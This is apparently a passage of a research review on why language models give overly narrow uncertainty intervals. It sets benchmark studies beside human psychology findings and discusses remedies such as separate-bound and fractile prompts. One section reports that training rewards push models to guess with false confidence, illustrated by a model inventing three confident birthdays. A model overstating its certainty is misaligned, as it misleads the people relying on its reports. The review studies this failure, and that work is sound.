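Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, tested whether the link between uncertainty and error holds across subjects. They asked six models, the strongest of which were Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's o4-mini, to give a full probability distribution for each of 178 statistics, such as the average funding raised by non-US, non-technology companies with more than ten employees. The models were usually less certain where they were less accurate on health statistics, but not reliably so on company funding and salaries. The strength of the link depended more on the subject than on the model.

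The models' estimates were about as good as an average of five records drawn at random from the data. O4-mini came closer to the truth than the five-record average on 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the funding statistics and 37% of the salary statistics. Renda and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort, the system prompt and how they asked for the distribution, but none of these changed the results much.

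Researchers can also test for overprecision by fixing the width of an interval and asking the model how confident it is that the interval contains the truth. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, with a task about lifespans. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the correct probability.

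| Range around the guess | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year either side | 34% | 10% |
| 20 years either side | 81% | 92% |

Confidence rose by 46 points when it should have risen by 82. So when models evaluate intervals, their confidence increases too little with width, much as the intervals they produce widen too little when a higher confidence level is requested.

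But the models differed greatly. Five of the eleven were *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Their confidence correlated with the actual probability at 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other six. On average, the reasoning models were 54% confident and right 54% of the time, while the others were 67% confident and right 53% of the time. The others also gave rounder numbers, with multiples of five making up 91% of their answers, compared with 61% for the reasoning models.

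This is the best evidence that some models have a usable sense of how uncertain a quantity is. But the task favors the models, because the life tables are public, so the models may have seen them in training, and all the questions are alike. Across all six of Michael and colleagues' tests, most of which were about choosing or checking answers, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were too confident on hard logic problems and not confident enough on easy science questions, a pattern also well known in people.

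On balance, stronger models' intervals seem to be informative about their uncertainty but much too narrow. Renda and colleagues' results on funding and salary questions suggest that this doesn't hold for every subject.

### Intervals in the wrong place

Low coverage doesn't always mean that an interval's main fault is its width. A model's whole distribution may be too high or too low.

Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, paused games of FreeCiv, a free strategy game modeled on Civilization, gave 24 models a written report on each game and asked for fractiles of quantities later in the game. They then ran each game forward 1,000 times, so they could compare each forecast with the whole range of possible outcomes. The intervals from the 5th to the 95th fractile should have contained 90% of the outcomes, but they contained only 22% to 77%.

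When the models' intervals missed, they were more often too low than too high. At most a quarter of outcomes should exceed a model's 75th fractile, but for forecasts 150 turns ahead, 56% did. Most quantities in the game grow strongly after the point where Lee and colleagues paused it, and the models forecast too little growth. Lee and colleagues found the same fault when they asked 28 models to forecast measles cases in American states between 1928 and 1962. For forecasts 20 weeks ahead, 82% of outcomes exceeded the 75th fractile.

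If the outcomes lie above an interval, widening it equally in both directions would eventually capture them, but the width added at the bottom would be wasted. No single correction would work everywhere, because the direction of the error varies. On one set of American health statistics, the models that Hobor and colleagues tested gave a median estimate of 18% when the true median was 40%, whereas the models in Renda and colleagues' study tended to guess too high in all three subjects.

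Some of the shortfall in the game may have arisen because the models saw only a partial report, while the 1,000 runs started from the complete state of the game. An ideal forecaster would have widened its intervals to allow for the missing information, but might still have placed some of them badly.

### What may distort these figures

The very low coverage that Hobor and colleagues found may be partly due to their wording. They asked for a percentage and a "95% confidence interval", which the models could have interpreted as a survey's margin of error. With 500 respondents and a true share of 20%, that margin is only about 3.5 percentage points either way, and it does not include the model's uncertainty about what the survey found.

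Renda and colleagues drew some of their statistics from the same American health survey and the same kind of job-market data, but told models to express uncertainty about the true population value. For the best models, over 80% of the true health and salary values fell within two standard deviations of the mean of the model's distribution. About 95% should if errors follow a bell curve, so the shortfall was far smaller. The models and the exact questions differed, so the wording may not explain the difference, but asking the same models both ways would be an easy test.

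Epstein and colleagues' test allowed only whole powers of ten as endpoints, which should have made the models' intervals contain the truth more often. A model whose 90% interval ends partway between two powers has to round outward, so well-calibrated intervals would contain the truth more than 90% of the time. However, the official answers are rough estimates, so some of the models' misses may be errors in the answer key.

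Memorized answers would also make models look better than they are. Epstein and colleagues' questions are in a public online collection, and Bahaj and colleagues' questions come from widely used tests. A model that has seen an answer in training can give a narrow interval that contains it, but this doesn't show how the model handles a quantity it doesn't know. Forecasts and newly calculated statistics mostly avoid this problem.

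Models might also do better with more time to think. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage of news forecasts rose from 65% at the lowest reasoning effort to 73% at the highest, but GPT-5.1's was about 77% at both. Hobor and colleagues found that more effort produced wider intervals without a significant change in coverage. But their comparison is flawed because models left many questions unanswered at low effort. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable answer to 89% of questions at that setting, mostly because it reached its text limit first. The questions that models answered at low effort tended to be easier, which would hide some of the benefit of thinking longer.

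Looking things up helps some models. Qin and Andriushchenko compared forecasts models made from the question alone, with some background, and with the news archive. Extra information generally improved coverage and scores, but the gains from searching were largest for weaker models with publicly available weights and small for the strongest models. When Hobor and colleagues let models search the web, Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical error more than doubled and Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 77%. They measured only accuracy in that experiment, not coverage. A lack of information can't fully explain the misses if models with a news archive still miss with at least a fifth of their 90% intervals.

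### The newest models

Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer versions generally had better coverage within each of the large American developers' model families. It is reasonable to expect that coverage has improved further since then, but there seem to be no published figures for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 on quantities they have to estimate from memory. The tests by Epstein and colleagues and by Bahaj and colleagues, which show the least response to the stated confidence level, used models that are now far behind current ones. Lee and colleagues' test is recent, but they ran the models at the lowest available reasoning setting wherever they could control it.

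The nearest evidence comes from data analysis. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, invented datasets, each with a short story about how its variables affect one another. In one story, a subsidy leads farmers to irrigate, and irrigation affects soil erosion. The models wrote and ran their own code, and in some tasks they had to estimate the size of an effect with a 95% interval.

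Leban and colleagues counted 1,623 seriously wrong numerical answers across all the models. In 60% of them, the estimate was acceptable, within about 25% of the truth, but the interval missed it. This share was between 54% and 66% for every model. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest errors overall, failing about 55 of 300 tasks in each run, yet 62% of its numerical failures were of this kind.

These are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often a 95% interval from GPT-6 Astra contains the truth. The intervals are also calculated from data, and when such intervals are too narrow, a common reason is that the analyst left out a source of error. GPT-6 Astra's lead over the other models came mostly from better reasoning about cause and effect. It had about 44 numerical failures in each run, close to the average for all twelve models, and the fault was still usually a good estimate with a bad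 interval.

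## Which human causes have a counterpart in a trained model

Models and people make much the same mistake with intervals, so it is tempting to give them the same remedies. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. In people, the remedy works by acting on a particular cause of narrow intervals.
2. Something that works like that cause makes models' intervals narrow.
3. The remedy acts on the model's version of the cause too.

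If all three hold, the remedy should help models. For example, asking people to look for reasons why their answer might be wrong may work by correcting a one-sided search of memory. For it to work the same way on a model, an answer the model has written must bias the text that follows. The request for contrary reasons must also change the interval, not just add reasons above it.

The first premise is uncertain, because psychologists usually have better evidence that a remedy works than of why it works. In Block and Harper's experiment, writing down a best guess raised coverage, although the anchoring theory implied that it would have no effect or lower coverage. Anyone who used that theory to choose remedies for models would have left this one out.

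The third premise can fail if a model judges its confidence before it considers any doubts. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 27B as it answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence. The model's internal state at the line break after the answer already contained much of the information behind the rating. When the researchers copied that state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, though the question and answer stayed the same. If intervals work like this, doubts raised after the answer have to overcome an existing judgment. But the researchers had told the model not to reason before rating its confidence, and a model that writes out its doubts may revise more.

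If a human cause of overprecision has no counterpart in a trained model, there is one less reason to expect a debiasing technique that targets that cause to work on the model. The technique could still work for reasons unrelated to human judgment.

The second premise needs the most work because each of the six human causes could have its own counterpart. A counterpart is *supported* if experiments show that it makes models too certain. It is *plausible* if models work in a way that could make them too certain but nobody has shown that it does, and *unsupported* if there is little reason to think it matters.

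### An answer already on the page

One-sided search may have a counterpart in a trained model. In most human writing, the sentences after an answer probably support it, so a model that has just written an answer may also go on to support it.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran the closest test in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They gave six models multiple-choice questions with a proposed answer, which appeared either as the model's own reply or in the user's message. All six were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on the confidence measure.

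However, they did this with all four options for each question, including ones the model would not have chosen. The extra confidence therefore came from the answer's position in the conversation, not from any reason the model had found to favor it. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) kept the position fixed and replaced models' wrong answers with the correct ones. In some cases confidence fell sharply, which means the models had been more confident in their own wrong answer than in the correct one. In others it rose or barely changed.

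These results make it plausible that models have a counterpart to one-sided search. But nobody has shown that models write one-sided reasons after an answer and then give narrower intervals because of them.

In a model, the counterpart of anchoring would be numbers already in the text pulling the bounds towards them. Two of the studies of models' intervals provide a rough test. Hobor and colleagues asked for a best estimate and then the two bounds, while Qin and Andriushchenko asked for the lower bound, then the median, then the upper bound. The intervals were too narrow in both studies, and much worse when the estimate came first. However, the questions and wording also differed, and the models may have written down a best guess in their reasoning before answering in either format.

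Hobor and colleagues say that models "anchor" on low values when they underestimate health statistics, but their questions contained no low number to anchor on, and they describe estimates that are too low, not intervals that are too narrow. As with people, numbers already in the text may well shift an interval, but the idea that they make it narrow is unsupported.

### One line of reasoning standing in for many

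When a model estimates how many foreign cars a country imports, it may assume in one run that a car lasts ten years and in another that it lasts fourteen. If the interval from each run reflects only the possibilities that came up in that run, it will be too narrow, just as a range based on four remembered countries is. Epstein and colleagues have proposed a formal version of this idea, in which a model considers only part of its own distribution at a time.

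If that is right, the full distribution of a model's possible answers should be wider than the intervals it writes. Epstein and colleagues' log-probabilities for GPT-4o-mini allow this comparison:

| Stated level | Coverage, written intervals | Coverage, from log-probabilities | Score, written intervals | Score, from log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
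| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Intervals built from the log-probabilities had much better coverage than the intervals the model wrote. At the 90% level, though, their interval score was worse, so they must have been wider than needed in some cases or still missed by a very large margin in others. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the model could reason briefly before writing an interval but had to reply with a bare number when the researchers read its log-probabilities. Answers given without reasoning may simply be more scattered.

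Sampling many answers won't reveal uncertainty if they are all the same. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took questions on which models had given a wrong answer with at least 95% probability and asked each question ten more times. In 68% of cases the models kept giving the same wrong answer. This follows almost automatically from how the researchers chose the questions, because an answer with a 95% probability will nearly always come up again. The result is therefore little evidence against using repetition on questions where a model's probabilities are more spread out.

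So this counterpart is plausible. The evidence on numerical answers comes from one small and now old model.

Random error has a more obvious counterpart, since the same model can give different bounds each time someone asks the same question. But by the same arithmetic as for people, errors equally common in both directions reduce coverage only slightly.

Michael and colleagues suggest that noise can also explain why models are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Their test with lifespans gives some reason to doubt this. Life tables fix the difficulty of each question in advance, so purely random errors in confidence should cancel out over many questions of equal difficulty, but they did not. The non-reasoning models' overconfidence rose by an average of 0.73 points for each point that the best achievable chance of success fell. The figure for Claude Haiku 3 was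 almost exactly 1, so its confidence hardly depended on difficulty. The reasoning models did much better, at 0.17. Random error exists in models, but it is probably a small part of the problem.

### Rewards for definite answers

People seem to give narrow ranges partly because listeners like informative answers. For a trained model, the counterpart to these listeners is the raters and automatic tests whose scores developers use to adjust it.

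In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI researchers Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance, so developers who want high scores will end up with models that guess. The same grading favors precise answers. "September 30" might earn a point where "Sometime in autumn" would not, even if the vaguer answer is much more likely to be true.

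They illustrate this with a question about Kalai's own birthday. They told DeepSeek-V3 to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates in three attempts. None was even in autumn, when his birthday falls. Each reply was precise, but comparing the three would have shown that they were unreliable.

This argument about incentives doesn't measure how much they change a model. There is some direct evidence on raters. Leng and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during post-training, often prefer confident responses whether or not they are correct, according to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues.

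Researchers can also compare models before and after post-training, as OpenAI did in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Before post-training, the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers were close to the share it got right, and afterwards they were further off. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-training still generally worsens calibration, even when it makes answers more accurate.

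A small calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose the evidence makes one answer 60% likely and another 40% likely. A model that learns to predict text receives the smallest penalty, on average, if it gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Now suppose that training rewards the model with one point for each correct answer. If it gives the first answer with probability p, its average reward is

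0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

which is highest when p is 1. Training therefore pushes the model to give the first answer every time, with a probability near 100%, although that answer is right only 60% of the time.

Experiments that separate the stages of post-training fit this account. Post-training often begins by teaching the model to copy example answers, which is still text prediction, and then uses rewards or people's preferences between pairs of answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one small model and finds that the version trained on preferences was badly calibrated, while the original and the version trained only on examples were better. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), rewarding Qwen3-8B for correct answers to mathematics problems raised its average confidence from 88% to over 98% and worsened its calibration.

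The damage also seems reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) measured the calibration error of a small Qwen model, which is the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right. Further training on example answers brought the error down to 3.4 points, while further training with rewards left it at 13.5.

Huang and colleagues measured how post-training affects confident mistakes, using five pairs of models and about 22,000 factual questions. Before post-training, each model assigned a probability of at least 95% to between 38 and 104 wrong answers. Afterwards the number was between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many, depending on the model. Correct answers at this level of confidence also increased, but by a smaller factor. For Qwen3-8B, the share of these confident answers that were wrong rose from 3% to 26%.

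Part of this comes from the conversational format. When the researchers removed it, the three models they tested made fewer confident mistakes, but still 4 to 14 times as many as before post-training. In the six models Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, post-training also had a larger effect than the format, adding an average of 13 points to calibration error, while the chat format added another 3.

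There is therefore good evidence that post-training can make models too sure of single answers, but this doesn't show that it narrows their intervals. Nearly all of these experiments measured the probabilities models assign to answers, whereas an interval is something a model states, and what it states can differ from those probabilities. The reasoning models in Michael and colleagues' lifespan test had been through extensive post-training, and their stated confidence was still close to correct on average.

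Some evidence suggests that models treat ranges as people do in conversation. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 for Montreal's population in 2027, its answer included an unrequested "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million, with no confidence level. Asking for a 90% interval made only a small difference to coverage, which also suggests this.

The obvious experiment is to ask the same model for intervals before and after post-training, but nobody seems to have published one. It requires models whose developers release both versions, and most of those are much weaker than the best current models.

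### Uncertainty that does not reach the interval

People in Soll and colleagues' experiments knew they were ignorant but hardly spread out their probabilities to account for it. A model would have the same problem if its internal state contained information about its uncertainty that its intervals did not reflect.

Such information does exist. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers compared Gemma 3 27B's internal state just before it answered multiple-choice questions with two visible measures, its stated confidence and the probability of its answer. Neither visible measure was a good substitute for the other. The internal state predicted both, and once the researchers accounted for it, each visible measure added almost nothing to the prediction of the other. Both measures therefore seem to capture only part of the information in the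 internal state.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, found that the question-level correlation between a model's stated confidence and the probability it gave its chosen answer averaged only 0.135 across 30 models. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence reflects information about the quality of an answer that the probabilities leave out, so the weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean that stated confidence is uninformative.

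Some of the loss may happen at identifiable places inside the model. Zhao and colleagues found a small set of components in two small models that push stated confidence upwards. Adjusting ten of them reduced calibration error from 49 points to 11 in one model and from 57 to 2 in the other. Lowering every confidence rating by a fixed amount, the equivalent of widening every interval uniformly, might have achieved much of this improvement. The lower error therefore doesn't show that the models became better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

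For numbers, the most direct evidence comes from *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026). The researchers gave Llama-2-7B sequences of numbers to continue and sampled 100 continuations of each. They then trained a *probe*, a small separate program, to predict the fractiles of those 100 continuations from the model's internal state before it had written any digits. On new sequences of the same kind, the probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's continuations. On unfamiliar types of real data, they contained 82%, or 68% if the researchers had trained the probe only on artificial sequences.

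So the spread of a model's possible answers is present before it begins to write. But these figures measure how often the intervals contained the model's own answers, not how often they contained the true value. If the model's answers cluster tightly around a wrong number, even a perfect probe will produce a narrow interval around it.

Qin and Andriushchenko found that models gave wider intervals where their errors were larger, so some of the signal evidently reaches the intervals. No one has yet tested how much of it is lost. One could train a probe to predict the size of a model's error from its internal state and check whether the probe does better than the width of the model's written interval. Until someone does this, the counterpart is supported for confidence ratings and plausible for intervals.

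### The rival explanation: imitation

Perhaps none of the six causes matters much in models, and they write narrow intervals because people do. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that models are overconfident because they imitate how people express certainty. If so, a model could be overprecise even if it shares none of the six causes.

Imitation could also make a remedy appear to work. Someone who has just written "this is a very rough guess" is more likely to continue with "50 to 500" than with "210 to 230". Prompting a model to explain how it might be wrong fills the text with doubts, and the model may then give a wider interval because it suits the tone. In that case, the prompt would be just as likely to widen the interval for quantities the model can estimate accurately as for those it can't.

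Zhang and colleagues found something similar with confidence ratings when they put criticism, approval or irrelevant remarks in front of the questions. Some of these remarks raised the models' stated confidence without bringing it closer to their internal probabilities. Imitation also seems to explain Claude Haiku 3's ratings in the lifespan test, which were all multiples of five and averaged 80% when the true figure was 53%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave round numbers only 18% of the time, and its ratings averaged 53% when the true figure was 54%. Imitation therefore seems a better explanation for older chat models than for reasoning models.

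To tell the two explanations apart, one has to check whether a prompt widens intervals most where the errors are largest. It is easy to get this check wrong. Suppose a model gives one interval that is 10 wide and another that is 100 wide, and its estimates are off by 8 and 80. A prompt that doubles every interval adds 10 to the first and 100 to the second, so it seems to add more width where the error is larger, although it has treated both questions alike. The right comparison is between two ratios:

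widening = width with the prompt / width without it

relative error = error without the prompt / width without it

In the example, both intervals have a widening of 2 and a relative error of 0.8. If the prompt makes a model consider things it had overlooked, widening should increase with relative error. If the prompt only changes the tone, the two should be only weakly related.

Qin and Andriushchenko compare the widths of different intervals under the same instructions. Their result shows that models have some information about their likely errors, which a remedy would need, but not that any prompt brings out more of it. Even a positive result could reflect imitation, because people write vaguer ranges about some subjects than others, and a model could copy that too by widening its intervals most for the harder subjects. The test should therefore compare questions within one subject, preferably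 about quantities that nobody has written about.

A control prompt would also help. Researchers could ask the model for specific reasons why its estimate might be wrong in one group of runs, and only to write in a cautious style in another. If the intervals widened equally in both groups, the reasons would not be contributing to the effect.

Which explanation is right can matter even to someone who only wants better intervals, because a prompt that stretches all intervals by about the same ratio is no better than uniform widening.

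### What researchers can do only with models

Even when a cause has a counterpart, the best remedy for a model may not be the one that psychologists used. A person who has just given a lower bound will remember it when asked for an upper bound, but a model won't if the second question comes in a new conversation without access to the first. The model's two answers are still less independent than those of two different people, because both are shaped by the same training.

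Researchers can also ask a model the same question thousands of times, whereas a person would get bored. Averaging that many answers removes nearly all the random error. The answers also show the model's whole spread, though post-training may have made that spread too narrow.

Researchers can read some models' uncertainty directly from their internal states instead of asking for it. In Piskorz and colleagues' main test, a probe of those states predicted the next number about as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 sampled answers. But the developers of the strongest models do not give outsiders access to internal states. Even log-probabilities are often unavailable. Of the three commercial models that Epstein and colleagues tested, only GPT-4o-mini provided enough of them.

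Developers can retrain a model to remove a cause that a prompt can only work around. If rewards for definite answers make intervals narrow, retraining is the natural remedy, and it has no close equivalent in a short experiment with students.

The six causes lead to different predictions about which remedies should work:

| Cause in people | Counterpart in a model | Strength of evidence | Remedy that should help |
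|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided search of memory | Text after an answer tends to support it | Plausible | Ask for contrary reasons before the model answers, or present the answer as someone else's |
| Taking a small sample for the whole | One line of reasoning stands in for many | Plausible | Combine many separate runs, or ask how likely given ranges are |
| Anchoring on a best guess | Numbers already written pull the bounds towards them | Unsupported as a cause of narrowness | Ask for each bound in a new conversation |
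| Preferring an informative answer | Post-training rewards definite answers | Supported for single answers, plausible for intervals | Reward honest intervals in training, or ask for probabilities over all outcomes |
| Random error in placing bounds | Bounds vary from run to run | Supported, but probably a small effect | Average the bounds from several runs |
| Not knowing how to allow for ignorance | Internal uncertainty only partly affects the width | Supported for confidence ratings, plausible for intervals | Calculate the interval from log-probabilities, internal states or probabilities over all outcomes |

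## Asking for the lower and upper bounds separately

The simplest remedy changes only the wording of the request. Suppose you want someone's 80% interval for the year in which people first flew in a hot-air balloon. The usual way is to have them complete one sentence:

- I am 80% sure that it happened between ___ and ___.

The alternative is to have them complete two:

- I am 90% sure that it happened after ___.
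- I am 90% sure that it happened before ___.

Someone who answers the second pair with 1750 and 1850 allows a 10% chance that the flight came before 1750 and a 10% chance that it came after 1850. That leaves 80% for the years between, which include the right answer, 1783. For a 90% interval, each sentence would use 95%.

The single sentence is slightly more permissive because it lets people leave out, for example, 5% on one side and 15% on the other. If short calls to a helpline are the most common and the average call lasts ten minutes, "1 to 23 minutes" and "0 to 16 minutes" might both contain 80% of the calls. So the two formats can produce intervals of different widths without anyone making a mistake. But both intervals are meant to contain the truth 80% of the time, so their coverage should be the same.

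### Results in people

In Soll and Klayman's first experiment, people were less overconfident when they gave the lower and upper bounds separately than when they gave a single range. The 32 participants gave 80% intervals for quantities from four domains. Their intervals contained the true value 39% of the time with a single range and 57% of the time with separate bounds, so asking for the bounds separately cut overconfidence from 41 percentage points to 23. The single ranges were less than half as wide as they needed to be, and the intervals from separate bounds were about two thirds as wide as needed. Dorst and Mandelkern cite this difference between the formats in arguing that the case for human overconfidence is overstated.

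These figures don't show whether the separate questions work better than uniform widening. If errors follow a bell curve, widening every range by a little over half would also have raised coverage from 39% to 57%.

In the second experiment, 30 people answered a third question, which asked for the median (50th fractile), the year, price or distance that the truth was equally likely to be above or below. Their 80% intervals had 66% coverage, but they were different people from those in the first experiment, so the median question may not account for the whole improvement. The third experiment compared the formats directly. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020), coverage in that experiment did not depend on whether people gave the median before, between or after the two bounds.

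Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, suggest that asking for each bound separately helps because it makes people consult their knowledge more than once, almost as if two different people had answered. People think of reasons the flight might have been early when looking for a lower bound, and reasons it might have been late when looking for an upper bound.

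In an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), which Mandel and colleagues describe, one group gave ordinary ranges, a second gave only lower bounds and a third gave only upper bounds. The gap between the second group's lower bounds and the third group's upper bounds was wider than the ordinary ranges. Nobody in the second and third groups answered twice, so a second look at the same question can't explain the extra width. People seem to put a bound further out when it is the only one they have to think about.

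Other ways of splitting a question can widen intervals. Park and Budescu describe a study by Jain and colleagues (2013) in which MBA students forecast three financial indicators three months ahead. Students who first made forecasts for one and two months ahead gave wider 90% intervals for the third month, even though they gave both bounds together each time.

The separate questions say 90% where the single question says 80%, and the higher number might also have an effect. This is probably a small part of the explanation, because people respond weakly to the stated level. When graduate business students forecast share prices in an experiment by Budescu and Du (2007), their 90% intervals contained the truth too rarely, their 70% intervals about as often as they should, and their 50% intervals too often. Dorst and Mandelkern's theory of guessing predicts this pattern.

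### A forecast where it made no difference

In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) found that asking for the bounds separately did not improve coverage. They asked 103 residents of Pittsburgh to forecast the city's high temperature one month later. Each person gave a 90% range, separate 5th and 95th fractiles, and probabilities for a set of temperature bands. The 90% ranges and the intervals between the separate fractiles each contained the true temperature 73.8% of the time.

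The separate fractiles produced wider intervals, averaging 33°F against 24°F. With equal coverage, the extra width worsens the interval score unless the misses are smaller. At the 90% level, each degree of a miss adds 20 points to the penalty, and about a quarter of the intervals missed, so the misses would have had to be nearly 2°F smaller on average to offset the extra width. Haran and colleagues attribute much of that width to eight people whose fractiles reached below 30°F or above 119°F.

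Coverage did not improve, possibly because the same people used all three formats, in a random order that the researchers did not record. Someone who has just thought about extreme temperatures for one format may give a wider range in the next, and the researchers found such a carryover in a later experiment. In another of their experiments, a separate group gave only a 90% range, for the temperature in Washington, and their coverage was 29%. The city, season and participants were different, so carryover may account for only part of the difference in coverage.

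There was also just one question, and the temperature was always between 67°F and 73°F on the days people were forecasting. Moving a lower bound from 40°F to 20°F would have widened an interval without making it any more likely to contain those temperatures. With many questions, some answers would be surprisingly low and others surprisingly high, so extra width on either side could help the intervals contain more of them.

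Chance is a less likely explanation. The experiment was large enough to detect a 15-point difference between separate fractiles and the temperature bands, so it would probably have detected a gain as large as the 18 points Soll and Klayman found. Their result covers four domains, which makes it better evidence about quantities in general, but the gain evidently depends on the task.

### Letting experts choose their own confidence

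Researchers who need estimates from experts often use a longer, four-step version, which Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) studied in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. The expert gives the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value and a best guess, then says how likely the interval is to contain the truth. In the older three-step procedure, the researcher sets the confidence level in advance. The fourth step therefore replaces interval production with interval evaluation, which usually produces less overconfidence.

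The three studies had 21, 24 and 34 participants, all experts in public health or ecology, who estimated quantities such as infection rates and populations of marine invertebrates. On average, their 80% intervals contained the truth 68% of the time. Speirs‐Bridge and colleagues describe this as a substantial improvement on previous studies, but those studies had different participants and questions. In their own comparison, the four-step procedure beat the three-step one by 0.61 standard deviations. The confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be almost nothing or very large.

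When experts choose their own confidence levels, someone has to convert their intervals to a common level before comparing them. Mandel and colleagues used this rule:

new lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper bound = B + (U − B) × S/C

L, U and B are the lowest value, the highest value and the best guess, C is the expert's confidence and S is the level the researcher wants. Suppose an expert gives 20 to 60 with a best guess of 30, and is 60% confident in that range. To get an 80% interval, the rule multiplies the distance on each side of the best guess by 80/60, which gives about 17 to 70. On a bell curve, going from 60% to 80% requires multiplying the distances by about 1.5, but the rule multiplies them by only 1.33. So even an expert whose stated confidence was right could end up with intervals that are too narrow.

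Mandel and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether constructing an interval first improves the best guess. Advocates of the four-step procedure argue that it should, because people consider extreme cases first and have no best guess to anchor on. In three experiments, 550 people answered questions such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head. Some gave their best guess before the interval and others gave it afterwards. Accuracy did not differ significantly in eight of the nine tests, and Mandel and colleagues recommend skepticism about the supposed benefit.

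Giving the best guess last may have a small benefit that most of the individual tests could not detect. In all nine comparisons, the people who did so were more accurate. Their average error was about 20 percentage points, against about 22 for the others.

But the order had no significant effect on the width of the intervals, the confidence people gave them or their coverage. After conversion to 80%, coverage was 65%, 67% and 62% in the three experiments. The lack of an effect counts against Block and Harper's finding that writing down a best guess first improves intervals, and also against the anchoring theory, which predicts the opposite. However, the experiments don't test separate bounds, because everyone gave the lowest and highest values on the same page.

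### Fractile prompts for language models

Many researchers already ask language models for separate fractiles, but usually for convenience rather than as a remedy for overprecision. Lee and colleagues asked for fractiles in their strategy-game test, while Qin and Andriushchenko asked for 90% intervals for numbers in the news. The questions were too different for a comparison of the results to show which format is better.

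Renda and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test. They asked a non-reasoning model, GPT-4o, and a reasoning model, o4-mini, for the same statistics in three ways. In the first prompt, they asked directly for the parameters of a probability distribution, such as the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve. In the second, they asked for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, and explained the 5th as a value with "only a 5 percent chance the true value is below this". In the third, they asked for a best guess and then a standard deviation.

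The three prompts produced about equally accurate estimates, but calibration differed between them. Renda and colleagues measured calibration by dividing each distribution a model gave into four equally likely parts and checking whether a quarter of the true values fell into each. Asking for fractiles gave the best calibration for GPT-4o, and asking directly did for o4-mini. For both models, the best prompt was the one that made the model state the most uncertainty.

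This makes it doubtful that fractiles have any special advantage. Both models were overconfident, so anything that widened their distributions would tend to improve calibration, and stretching them might have worked equally well. The prompts also differed in other ways. The direct prompt told the model to propose at least three different distributions, work out the 68% and 95% intervals for each, and compare them. That instruction, rather than the request for a mean and standard deviation, could be why o4-mini did better with it.

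None of the three prompts asked for a single range, and the fractile prompt asked for all five values in one reply. Other work on getting prior beliefs from models doesn't fill the gap. *Had enough of experts?* (2024) describes a method that gets quartiles from human experts through a series of questions, but it tests models with a simpler approach that has no group of experts and no worked examples. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) mentions a project by Capstick and colleagues that asks models for means and standard deviations, but itself uses log-probabilities.

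### One conversation or two

When a model gives both bounds in one conversation, the first bound may influence the second, and both may rest on the same assumptions. In two separate conversations, the model has to work out each bound without seeing the other. This resembles Teigen and Jørgensen's experiment, in which different people gave the lower and upper bounds.

It is natural to expect wider intervals from this, because the two bounds can come from different lines of reasoning. But mixing bounds from different runs does not widen intervals on average. Suppose that a model asked for a range says "70 to 90" half the time and "95 to 115" the other half, and that the truth is 100. Its coverage is 50%. Now take the lower bound from one run and the upper bound from another. There are four equally likely results:

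| Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Contains 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90 | 20 | No |
| 95 | 115 | 20 | Yes |
| 70 | 115 | 45 | Yes |
| 95 | 90 | −5 | No |

Coverage is still 50%, and the average width is still 20. The same holds in general, as long as the bounds don't cross. An interval misses if the truth is below the lower bound or above the upper one, and neither probability depends on which run supplied the other bound. The expected interval score doesn't change either. So separate conversations can help only if the model places a bound differently when asked for it alone, as people apparently do.

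Reasoning models might instead estimate the whole range first and then report only the requested bound, in which case the second conversation would make little difference.

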